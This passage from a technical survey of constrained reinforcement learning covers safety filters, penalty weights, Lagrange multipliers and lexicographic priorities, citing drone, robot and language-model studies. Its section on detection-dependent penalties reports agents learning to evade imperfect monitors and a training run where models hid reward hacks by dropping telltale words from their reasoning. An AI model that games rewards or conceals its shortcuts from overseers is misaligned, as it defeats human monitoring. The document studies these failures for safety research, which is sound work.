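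The analysis doesn't cover PPO, which many filter experiments use. Langlois and Everitt did test REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method and the most similar algorithm they tried, on a problem where the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, slightly worse than the −0.46 of the three algorithms that estimate action values and far below the evolution strategy's 0.55. They left explaining this result to future work.

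They also used causal diagrams to describe which algorithms have an incentive to avoid oversight. The main diagram could suggest that the agent observes the modification before it acts. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) later redrew it in *Discovering Agents* and warned that such diagrams can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives if they leave out dependencies between parts of the system. The convergence proofs and the experiments don't rely on the diagrams.

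### Training a drone with its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied three changes to the training of a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. They used PPO and a predictive filter, which looks for a safe plan whose first action is close to the one the agent proposed.

1. *Filtering training actions.* The filter corrects the agent's actions during training as well as in use. The training data credit the result to the proposed action.
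2. *Penalising corrections.* The reward falls by α times the squared size of the correction.
3. *Resetting to safe states.* Each episode starts from a randomly drawn state, but only if the filter can find a safe plan from there. Otherwise the program draws again.

The first tests, run in simulation, covered every combination of filtering, penalties and safe resets. The drone had to follow a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use, so tracking it perfectly would have broken the limits. Filtering brought violations during training close to zero, penalties made the controls smoother, and safe resets sped up learning.

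With all three changes and α = 1, the return with the filter on was 214.1 out of a possible 250, compared with 200.2 for an agent that trained without a filter or penalty. Violations fell from 82.8% of training steps to 0.22%. Some remained because the filter's limits were slightly soft, which ensured that it could always find a solution. Each training step took about five times as long, but the agent needed about a tenth as many steps to reach 80% of its final return.

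For the flights on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new controllers in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times with the filter on. The maximum return was 375. The violations in the table happened during training in the simulator.

| Training | Training violations | Return in real flights |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47.7% | 263.5 |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per violation | 14.3% | 311.7 |
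| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 11.9% | 314.2 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 2.7% | 305.5 |

The strongest correction penalty cut violations from 47.7% to 2.7% and raised the return by 16%. The best return, 316.1 at α = 1, was 20% above the first controller's. Most of this gain doesn't require a filter in training, since a simple penalty for violations raised the return by 18%, to 311.7. The difference between these two returns is no larger than the typical variation between flights of the penalised controller. The filter's clearer benefit is safer training, which would matter most for a drone that learns by flying in the real world.

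### Learning to cooperate with a filter

Wu and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game. They describe a policy that learns to "cooperate with the filter", meaning that it adopts strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. They gave the policy no description of the filter and no penalty for corrections. The filter was on throughout training, and a strategy that triggered overrides that hurt its play won less often. They then used the same filter in the matches.

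To test whether this training mattered, the researchers added the filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without it. The table shows the results for a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, averaged over five training runs. The safe rate is the share of games in which the robot committed no violation.

| Training without the filter | Win rate | Win rate, filter added | Safe rate | Safe rate, filter added |
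|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO (cost budget) | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and had a safe rate of 87.9%. Adding the filter after training made three of the four other policies safer, but three of the four won less often. The policy whose training episodes ended at a violation became no safer, and its win rate fell by 22 percentage points.

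In the symmetric game, where both robots race for a line, the late filter did less damage. It raised safe rates by up to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7. The policy that trained with the filter still won 76.5% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the best of the others. It was also harder to exploit. Its strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 points, while every other policy had an opponent with a margin of at least 54 points.

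Wu and colleagues also tested the robots against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven attacks and lasted until time ran out in seven defences. The best rival scored in five attacks and lasted in six defences. The rivals had no filter in these trials, so the results don't show whether the stage at which a designer adds one matters.

Wu and colleagues explain the results by saying that policies trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions, which leads to frequent interventions. But they measured wins, safety and exploitability and didn't report how often the filter intervened, so the evidence for cooperation is indirect.

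*FAITH* reports a similar comparison for a simulated car that gets more reward by driving near a boundary. A policy trained through the paper's filter had a return of 19.20, while one that wasn't had a return of 8.96 once the filter corrected its actions. The first policy was safe in 100% of episodes and the second in 98.4%.

Training with a filter can also affect how agents handle hazards that the filter doesn't cover. In *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter kept a vehicle away from obstacles, but agents that trained with it hit the curb more often than agents that trained without it.

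### Removing the filter

If a filter catches every mistake during training, the agent may never learn to avoid them itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this by training simulated drones with a filter and then switching it off.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
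| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The controller with the best filtered return lost 85% of that return without the filter. With a penalty ten times as large, the average return didn't change, although individual results varied much more. But every controller broke the limits when it flew without the filter, so a good return doesn't mean the filter is no longer needed.

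Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues ran the largest study of this problem, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested each one with the filter on and off. They concluded that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter, and that this varies with the random seed. In one version of the two-dimensional docking task, PPO agents docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention changed these figures to 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, agents with the penalty did equally well with or without the filter. On the pendulum, agents did not depend on the filter, whether or not they were penalized.

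An agent can depend on a filter to stay within speed limits even if its success rate barely changes when the filter is off. With another type of filter in the two-dimensional task, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of tests with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limits in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. Agents trained with the penalty broke them in about 1 step out of 703.

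Hamilton and colleagues also trained some agents on the executed action instead of the proposed one. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for the full 200 steps with the filter on, but the filter intervened about 28 times per episode. With the filter off, they lasted 65 steps on average. Agents trained the same way with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, lasted all 200 steps without the filter. These results fit Krasowski and colleagues' advice to train on executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

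Agents trained with penalties for violations but no filter were consistently among the best when no filter was running. Agents trained with both a filter and a penalty often did even better with PPO, but they did worse with SAC. Hamilton and colleagues rate penalties alone as the most effective choice overall, and a filter with a penalty as the most effective when training itself must be safe.

Some designers want to remove the filter after training. A humanoid robot's limited computing power and imprecise sensors make it hard to run a filter at every control step. *CBF-RL* filters actions during simulated training and rewards the policy for proposing actions that need no correction. A real robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. These demonstrations show that a policy can learn much of what the filter enforced. However, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient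 Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, the filter's guarantee applies to the filtered action, so a designer who needs that guarantee has to keep the filter.

### Deploying under a stricter filter

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a policy under one filter and then deploys it under a stricter one. Such a change must be common, since companies tighten their rules and engineers widen safety margins after an accident.

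Two of the experiments above changed the filter after training without making the limits stricter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had their filter match one proposed action during training and two during testing, which made the controls less jerky. *FAITH* kept the same policy and estimate of what is safe, but replaced the trained correction network with a search through 1,025 sampled actions. The car's return fell only from 19.20 to 18.84, but the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 96.9%.

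The effect of a stricter filter probably depends on what it does with blocked actions. Suppose the hotel agent has learned to propose C because its filter blocks B. If the company then bars C and the filter replaces it with E, the agent earns 0 even though D is available and worth 4. Penalizing corrections during training wouldn't have prevented this, because the filter never corrected C. The loss can be smaller with projection. If a car has learned to steer at 20° and the limit drops to 15°, the filter reduces the angle to 15°, which may be close to the best permitted angle.

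The policy won't adjust to the new filter by itself if its training has ended. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in reinforcement learning generally, the training process adapts when actions start to have different effects, but the finished policy usually doesn't. The designer therefore has to train it again under the new filter. In *FAITH*, a new policy trained through an existing filter had a return of 18.46, close to the 19.20 of the policy that had trained alongside that filter, so a finished filter can be reused in training.

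## Penalties and strict priorities

Masks and safety filters keep the permission check separate from the ranking. A penalty design merges the two, so the agent obeys a rule only if the penalty outweighs what it would gain by breaking it. If no gain should justify a violation, the designer can instead give each option separate safety and task scores, compare options on safety first, and use the task score only to break ties.

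### The weight as an exchange rate

The simplest penalty has a fixed weight *w*. If *J*_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and *J*_C(π) its expected total cost, training maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - w\, J_C(\pi)$$

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives three reasons why this approach is popular. It turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard training software can handle. It requires only that the weighted sum has a gradient. Each training step takes about as much computation as it would without the penalty.

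The weight acts as an exchange rate. With *w* = 3, the agent accepts another unit of cost whenever it gains more than 3 units of reward. Designers usually know how much cost they can accept, such as five violations a month, but not what a violation is worth in units of reward, so they have to find the weight by training an agent, measuring its cost and trying again.

### A budget that no fixed penalty can meet

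Sometimes no exchange rate produces the right amount of cost. Suppose action *a* has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action *b* has neither, and the budget for expected cost is 0.3. If the agent plays *a* with probability *p*, its expected reward and its expected cost are both *p*. The best policy within the budget therefore plays *a* 30% of the time. With a penalty, the agent's score is

$$p - w\,p = (1 - w)\,p$$

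If *w* is below 1, the score rises with *p*, so the agent always plays *a* and uses more than three times its budget. If *w* is above 1, the agent always plays *b* and gives up the 0.3 of reward it could have earned. If *w* is exactly 1, every value of *p* scores zero, so training does not favor 30% over any other value.

The cause is that the highest reward available here rises with cost in a straight line, with a slope of 1. Under a penalty with weight *w*, the best point is where the slope equals *w*. If the line flattened out as cost increased, different weights would lead to different points. On this straight line, a weight of 1 gives every point the same score, and any other weight leads to one of the ends.

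When the curve bends the other way, even the theoretically correct weight can be useless. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of choosing *x* between 0 and π/2 to make cos *x* as small as possible, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.6, the best permitted choice is *x* ≈ 0.64, where sin *x* is 0.6 and cos *x* is 0.8. The penalty version minimises

$$\cos x + w \sin x$$

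For any *w* below 1, the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. For any *w* above 1, the answer is 0, which meets the limit but leaves cos *x* at 1 instead of 0.8. The standard theory of constrained optimisation gives a weight of 0.75 for this problem. At that weight, the best permitted choice has a total of 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25, which is the highest in the range and therefore the worst score.

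This can't happen in a *convex* problem, where the score of a blend of two solutions is never worse than the same blend of their scores. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in such problems the right weight makes the constrained optimum one of the best-scoring solutions, though not necessarily the only one. For example, the choice between *a* and *b* is convex in *p*, and at *w* = 1 every policy gets the best score, including the 30% policy.

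### When a penalty is exact

A fixed penalty reproduces the constrained optimum in some common cases. When an agent makes a single choice from a short list and each forbidden option counts as one violation, the penalty weight only has to exceed the gap in value between the best forbidden option and the best permitted one. That gap was 2 in the hotel example.

The same reasoning covers an agent that acts repeatedly, if it has finitely many states and actions, its cost budget is zero and some policy meets that budget. Such an agent has finitely many policies that don't randomise, so the violating ones among them have a smallest expected cost. A large enough weight makes all these violating policies score worse than the best safe policy, but the weight may have to be very large. For example, if a shortcut earns 2 more than the safe route and breaks a rule 1 time in 1,000, its expected cost is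 0.001, so the weight has to exceed 2,000.

When the budget is above zero, a designer can penalise only the excess:

$$J_R(\pi) - w \max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi) - B\right)$$

In the example with *a* and *b*, the agent then incurs no penalty until *p* exceeds 0.3. Above that, it gains 1 and loses *w* per unit increase in *p*, so every weight above 1 makes *p* exactly 0.3. In the cosine example, every weight above 2 gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods of this type from their criticism because these methods penalise violations of the limit rather than the cost itself.

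The excess depends on the policy's average cost over many runs, so a designer can't subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent plays *a*. Whether a given play counts as excess depends on how often the agent plays *a* elsewhere. The training program has to estimate the average, and near the limit a small error in the estimate switches the penalty on or off.

### Adjusting the weight during training

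A Lagrange multiplier avoids choosing the weight in advance. It turns the problem into one with two opposing steps, in which the policy maximises a score and the multiplier λ minimises it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - B \right) \right]$$

The usual method alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and updating the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta \left( J_C(\pi_k) - B \right)\right)$$

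The step size η determines how fast the weight reacts when the policy is over or under budget.

In the earlier choice between *a* and *b*, with η = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 after *a*, which costs 1, and falls by 0.15 after *b*, which costs nothing. If the weight starts at zero and the agent always plays the best action for the current weight, the weight goes through 0, 0.35, 0.70, 1.05, 0.90, 1.25, 1.10 and 0.95, and the agent plays *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *b*, *a*. The weight never settles. It can stay near 1 only if its rises and falls balance, which happens when the agent plays *a* 30% of the time.

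So the policies are right only when averaged over training. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy will either always play *a* or always play *b*. One remedy is to save many policies and draw one at random for each run, which restores the 30% average.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that training with the optimal multiplier held fixed is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. In the *a* and *b* example, the two problems have the same optimal value but not the same optimal policies. With the optimal multiplier of 1, the bracketed expression equals 0.3 for every policy, which is the most the agent can earn within its budget. Since every policy gets the same score, maximizing the expression doesn't single out the 30% policy.

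A weight that responds only to accumulated violations tends to overshoot. It is still high when the cost has already come down, so the agent becomes too cautious, the weight drops, and the violations return. A *PID controller*, a standard device in control engineering, adds two terms:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; K_P\, \xi_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, \partial_k\right)$$

Here ξ is the current excess over the budget, *I* is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is how much the cost has risen since the last update. The designer chooses the three *K* values, so the method replaces one hard-to-choose number with three.

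### How well the weights work in practice

Joshua Achiam and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem with fixed weights in their 2017 paper introducing CPO, the cost-budget method used as a baseline in several experiments above. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward by running in a circle and incurred a cost when it left a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ignored the constraint, and with a weight of 5 it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO needs no preset weight because it recalculates the trade-off at every update, using estimates of how the update would change reward and cost. The results show that the outcome on this task is sensitive to the weight, but a value between 1 and 5 might have worked.

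Spoor and colleagues ran a much larger study on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, four about moving around obstacles and four about running fast without breaking a speed limit. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 and charted the highest return available at each level of cost. They used these charts to find the best fixed weight for two cost limits per task, and compared it with the ordinary multiplier update and a PID version. They trained ten agents per setting, for 2,480 runs in total. The table counts results over the 16 combinations of task and limit.

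| Weight | Average cost over the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 7 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Ordinary update | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the remaining combination, all three methods exceeded the limit. The ordinary update failed four times, and in three of those it exceeded a limit of 25 by less than 2 units. The PID version sometimes missed by much more. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, its average cost was 27.5. Its return there was 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary update, so an experimenter who looked only at returns would have picked the agent that broke the limit.

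The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fixed weights or to PID. Spoor and colleagues took the fixed weights from smoothed curves, which they say explains some of the misses. They tested PID with a single group of settings that left out the term for rising cost.

Averages also hide large differences between runs. In the HalfCheetah task with a limit of 400, the fixed weight did best, with an average cost of 284. But the standard deviation was 428, so some of the ten agents must have been far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

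The charts help explain why no method was best throughout. In the Circle task, lowering the permitted cost reduces return only slightly until the cost is down to about 20, then reduces it sharply. In the Button task, the line is fairly straight, which makes a fixed weight hard to choose. In the Hopper task, the line is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that. A method can therefore look good at one limit and bad at another on the same task, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits.

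### Several penalties in one score

Multipliers become harder to interpret when the learning algorithm rescales the score, as *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) does. Many developers train language models with GRPO. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The model then learns to produce answers with positive rescaled rewards more often.

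A developer who has a reward *R* and several costs *C*ₖ can apply this step in two places. The common choice is to add everything up, with its weights, and standardise the sum. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that each cost's weight, measured on a standardised scale, then becomes

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\, \frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

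where σ is a standard deviation within the group and *S* is the weighted sum. Since *S* contains all the weights, changing one of them changes the effective value of the rest.

Suppose the reward and the first cost each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the second cost has a standard deviation of 0.1 because its rule is rarely broken, and the three are uncorrelated. If all the weights are 1, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the effective weights are 0.70 for the reward, 0.70 for the first cost and 0.14 for the second. If the first rule is then broken too often and its multiplier rises to 3, the standard deviation of the sum rises to 1.58. The first cost's effective weight rises by only about a third, to 0.95, and the second cost's falls to 0.06, although nothing about the second rule has changed.

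Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately and then add them up with their weights. In their notation the result for answer *i* is

$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{C_k,i}$$

where each *Z* is a standardised score. Raising one multiplier no longer shrinks the others through a shared denominator. (Their multipliers still compete, because the method makes all the weights sum to 1.)

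The summed version "distorts" the weights between prompts, but not within a single group. It divides the whole update for a prompt by one number, the group's standard deviation, so the reward and the costs keep the ratio that the multipliers prescribe in their original units. But when a group's answers barely differ, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the update, so that prompt counts for more.

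Standardising separately changes the original exchange rate between reward and penalty, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. In a group of 16 answers, a violation lowers an answer's score by 2λ if half the answers break the rule, but by 4.1λ if only one does. This is probably an advantage for a constraint, because the penalty for each violation grows as violations become rarer, which helps with strict limits. A multiplier that adjusts itself also doesn't need a fixed meaning in units of reward. But if a designer knows what a violation is worth, the summed version is closer to what they want.

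In one experiment by Girgis and colleagues, an agent crossed a 10×10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and the agent's battery ran down unless it stopped to recharge. They set limits of 1% for touching lava and for letting the battery run low. Standardising separately made learning more stable here. The researchers report better compliance with the limits and equal or better task performance across this experiment, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning.

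### Should a designer start with constraints?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that when a requirement is non-negotiable, designers should state it as a constraint and look for a method that can solve the constrained problem. They object to penalties because sometimes no penalty weight works, and because finding one that does can take repeated training. In one example, at least half of a neural network's connections had to be zero. The first two penalty weights tried left 25% and 85% of the connections, and it took five more rounds of training to find one that came close to 50%. An earlier study had solved the same problem in one run with an adjusted multiplier. The search is harder with several constraints because their penalty weights interact. A penalty weight that works for one network or dataset may also fail for another.

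They also object that a penalty changes what the requirement means. An auditor can check whether an agent stays within a limit, but can't tell from a penalty weight of 0.8 how many violations to expect. Designers then have to measure compliance after training, and if they have just trained an expensive model, they may be tempted to accept a small violation in return for better performance.

Their argument is limited in scope, since they accept penalties for soft preferences, such as a mild preference for shorter answers. An adjusted multiplier is also still a penalty at each step of training, and the agent can violate the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. The results from Spoor and colleagues show that the agent can still be over the limit at the end of training, even when the problem is stated correctly.

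Penalties can also vary with how close an agent comes to breaking a rule. A yes-or-no rule treats a car that stops 1 cm from a wall the same as one that stops 10 m away, but a penalty that grows as the car gets closer gives the learning algorithm a gradient to follow before anything goes wrong. For the same reason, penalties proportional to a filter's corrections can restore a lost learning signal. A penalty also still ranks the options when all of them are forbidden, so the agent can pick the least harmful one, whereas a mask or filter needs a separate fallback.

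These advantages apply mostly to training. A designer can train the agent with a penalty and enforce the limit with a filter when the agent is in use, as in several of the drone and spacecraft experiments in the previous section.

### Penalties that depend on detection

A penalty works only when something detects the violation. If a monitor detects a violation with probability *q* and the penalty is *P*, the expected penalty is *qP*. The hotel agent gains 2 by booking B instead of C, so the penalty must exceed 2 if the monitor detects every forbidden booking, and 4 if it detects half of them. If the agent finds a way to book B that the monitor detects only 1 time in 20, the penalty must exceed 40.

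Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies this kind of analysis to AI agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. If violating still earns more reward on average, training favours agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the designers want. More training can make this worse, because the agent gets better at evading the monitor and *q* falls. A better monitor raises the expected penalty for a violation but doesn't remove the incentive. Baum adds that separate training in good behaviour may not help if the agent can tell it apart from ordinary tasks, because the agent could then follow the rules only during that training.

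Google reported a case in which training reduced the evidence of violations but not the violations themselves. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small, non-production training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacks*, shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task as intended.

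During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently rose from 11 to 46, and the number mentioned openly fell from 89 to 80. So the model mentioned nearly as many shortcuts as before but used far fewer of the words that would make them easy to find.

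Google compared this with a similar run in which the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, but the evidence is a comparison between two runs.

Training on written reasoning can also happen by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several such incidents ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers use the affected models to start their training. It also notes that Anthropic relied little on reading its models' reasoning when assessing their risks.

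In the hotel example, this is like penalising the agent for explaining why it booked B. The agent can avoid the penalty by booking C or by leaving out the explanation, and it loses nothing by leaving out the explanation.

### Strict priority

With a *strict* or *lexicographic* priority, each option has two scores. The agent compares options by the first score and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose the hotel agent's first score is the number of rules a room breaks and its second is the room's value. B breaks one rule, while C, D and E break none, so B would lose even if its value rose from 9 to 9 million. The agent chooses C, which has the highest value of the other three.

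For a choice like this, strict priority gives the same result as filter-then-rank unless every option breaks a rule. In that case, a filter leaves nothing to choose from, while an agent with a strict priority picks an option that breaks the fewest rules.

A very large penalty can lead to different choices than a strict priority when chance is involved. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 1 million, booking D for certain is worth 4, and another option is worth 7 but has a small probability of leading to a violation. With the penalty, the agent prefers the risky option if that probability is below 3 in a million. A larger penalty only lowers this threshold. Under a strict priority on expected violations, the agent rejects the risky option however small the probability is.

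Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences require this kind of double score. The usual theory of expected utility derives a single score from four axioms about choices between lotteries:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
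- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Strict priority satisfies all of them except continuity. Let X be room C, Y be room D, and Z be a forbidden booking. A gamble between C and the forbidden booking is worse than D if it includes any chance of the forbidden booking and better than D if it includes none, so no such gamble is exactly as good as D. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that dropping continuity leads to scores that are ordered lists of numbers, compared one number at a time. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to Markov decision processes.

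They also find that the best policies under a strict priority keep many convenient properties that constrained problems lack. In the example with *a* and *b*, the best policy for the constrained problem has to randomise, playing *a* 30% of the time. Under a strict priority, the agent can first discard every action that isn't among the safest, then solve an ordinary decision problem with the actions that remain. If there are finitely many states and actions, it never needs to randomise. Here it would always play *b* and get no reward, because *a* is less safe and a strict priority doesn't let the designer allow even a small loss of safety.

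### Why the second objective can lose its say

The task score matters only when options tie on safety. If the safety score counts broken rules, ties are common. If it measures something finely graded, such as the probability of a collision, ties hardly ever happen. Take three routes for a car:

| Route | Collision risk | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 0.101% | 20 minutes |
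| 3 | 2.000% | 15 minutes |

Under a strict priority on safety, the car takes Route 1, which is 40 minutes longer than Route 2 but lowers the collision risk by 1 in 100,000. If staying at home is an option and has no collision risk, the car stays at home.

A coarse score can become a fine one when the agent is unsure of the facts. Suppose the hotel agent's list of company rules is slightly out of date, so there is a 0.2% chance that C is now forbidden and a 0.1% chance that D is. The expected number of violations is 0.002 for C, 0.001 for D and zero for booking nothing. An agent that minimises expected violations before considering anything else will therefore book nothing.

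Learned estimates cause a further problem, because a neural network will almost never give identical scores to two equally safe actions. The agent then picks the action whose score has the more favourable error, and the task has no influence on its choice.

### Slack

One solution is to treat nearly equal safety scores as tied. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) built this into several learning algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Let *Q*₁ be the agent's estimate of an action's long-run value for safety and *Q*₂ its estimate for the task. At each step, the version based on action values works as follows:

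1. Find the highest *Q*₁ among the available actions.
2. Keep every action whose *Q*₁ is within a tolerance τ, the *slack*, of that maximum.
3. Among those, choose the action with the highest *Q*₂.

The set of actions kept after step 2 is

$$\mathcal{A}_1(s) = \left\{ a : Q_1(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - \tau \right\}$$

When the agent updates *Q*₂, its estimate for the task, it must use the best next action within the narrowed set, for the same reason that Q-learning with a mask must ignore barred actions. With more than two objectives, the agent repeats the narrowing for each one in order.

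With a slack of 0.05 percentage points, the car keeps Routes 1 and 2 and takes Route 2, which is much faster.

The slack τ must allow for errors in the estimates. If each estimate can be off by up to *e*, two equally safe actions can appear to differ by 2*e*, so τ must be at least 2*e* to keep both. But an action that appears to be within 2*e* of the best can really be up to 4*e* worse. If the car's risk estimates are off by up to 0.1 percentage points, a slack large enough to keep all equally safe actions can therefore allow an extra risk of 0.4 points, far more than the difference between Routes 1 and 2.

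Slack also adds up. An agent that gives up τ of safety at each of many steps can lose up to

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

in total, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the slack. It is the same build-up as with a mask that permits a small risk at every step.

Skalse and colleagues also developed algorithms that adjust a policy directly instead of choosing actions by their values. These algorithms first find how well the agent can do on the first objective, then improve the second while keeping the first within τ of that level. They enforce this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, so the strict priority is implemented as an adjusted penalty. Skalse and colleagues proved that both the value-based and the policy-based algorithms converge to policies with the intended priorities, under conditions on how the algorithms learn.

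In their safety experiments, low cost was the first objective and task reward the second. They compared their agents with established constrained-learning methods on simulated tasks such as driving through an intersection. This comparison needs care because the agents have different aims. An agent with a cost limit of 10 has no reason to reduce its expected cost further once it reaches 10. A lexicographic agent with little slack keeps reducing it, even if that means losing most of the reward. Its lower cost therefore reflects its objective and doesn't by itself show that its algorithm learns better.

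### Thresholds

A designer can instead decide how much safety is enough. With a threshold *t*, the agent replaces its safety score *v*₁ with

$$\min(v_1,\; t)$$

and all options at or above the threshold tie. If the car counts any risk up to 0.2% as safe enough, Routes 1 and 2 tie and it takes Route 2, as it did with slack.

The two methods differ when the available options change. Suppose Routes 1 and 2 are closed, and Route 4 has a risk of 2.04% and takes 10 minutes. With a slack of 0.05 percentage points, Routes 3 and 4 count as tied, and the car takes Route 4 because it is faster. With a threshold of 0.2%, neither route meets it, so the car takes Route 3 because it is safer.

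Now suppose all four routes are open, and a new Route 5 has a risk of 0.04% and takes 90 minutes. With slack, only risks up to 0.09% count as tied with the best, so Routes 1 and 2 drop out and the car takes Route 5. With the threshold, it still takes Route 2. Slack is a comparative rule, like the harm rule in the section on when the order makes no difference, so whether a route passes depends on which other routes are on the list. If Route 5 is closed and the agent applies slack before checking feasibility, it can reject Route 2 because of a route it can't take. A threshold tests each route separately, which avoids this problem as long as at least one feasible route meets it.

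A threshold makes strict priority very similar to an ordinary constraint. If some options meet the threshold, the agent picks the best of them and has no reason to be safer than the threshold requires. If no option meets it, an ordinary constrained problem has no solution, but an agent with a strict priority still reduces the risk as far as it can.

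## Why the best permitted action often lies at the limit

When a good optimiser would do better by breaking a rule, it tends to go as far as the rule allows. We assume for now that the permission check applies the written rule without mistakes, but the rule itself may still fail to capture what its author wanted.

### Why the best policy spends its whole budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Suppose that some policy meets the cost budget *B*, but that none of the policies with the highest possible reward does. Then every policy that is optimal within the budget satisfies

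$$J_C(\pi^*) = B$$

where *J*_C is expected total cost. The proof assumes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

1. Suppose an optimal policy π\* within the budget costs less than *B*. Let π_r be a policy that earns the most when nothing is forbidden. By assumption, it costs more than *B*.
2. π_r must earn strictly more than π\*. If they earned the same, π\* would be a highest-reward policy that meets the budget, and by assumption there is none.
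3. Before each run, toss a weighted coin and follow π_r with probability λ and π\* otherwise. The expected reward and the expected cost are then weighted averages of those of the two policies.
4. Any λ above zero raises the reward. The cost stays within the budget as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{B - J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi_r) - J_C(\pi^*)}$$

The right-hand side is above zero, so a suitable λ exists. The mixture meets the budget and earns more than π\*, which contradicts the claim that π\* was optimal.

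An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies has to remember the result for the rest of the run, which an ordinary policy can't do. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. For any mixture of two policies, some single policy has the same shares, and therefore the same reward and cost.

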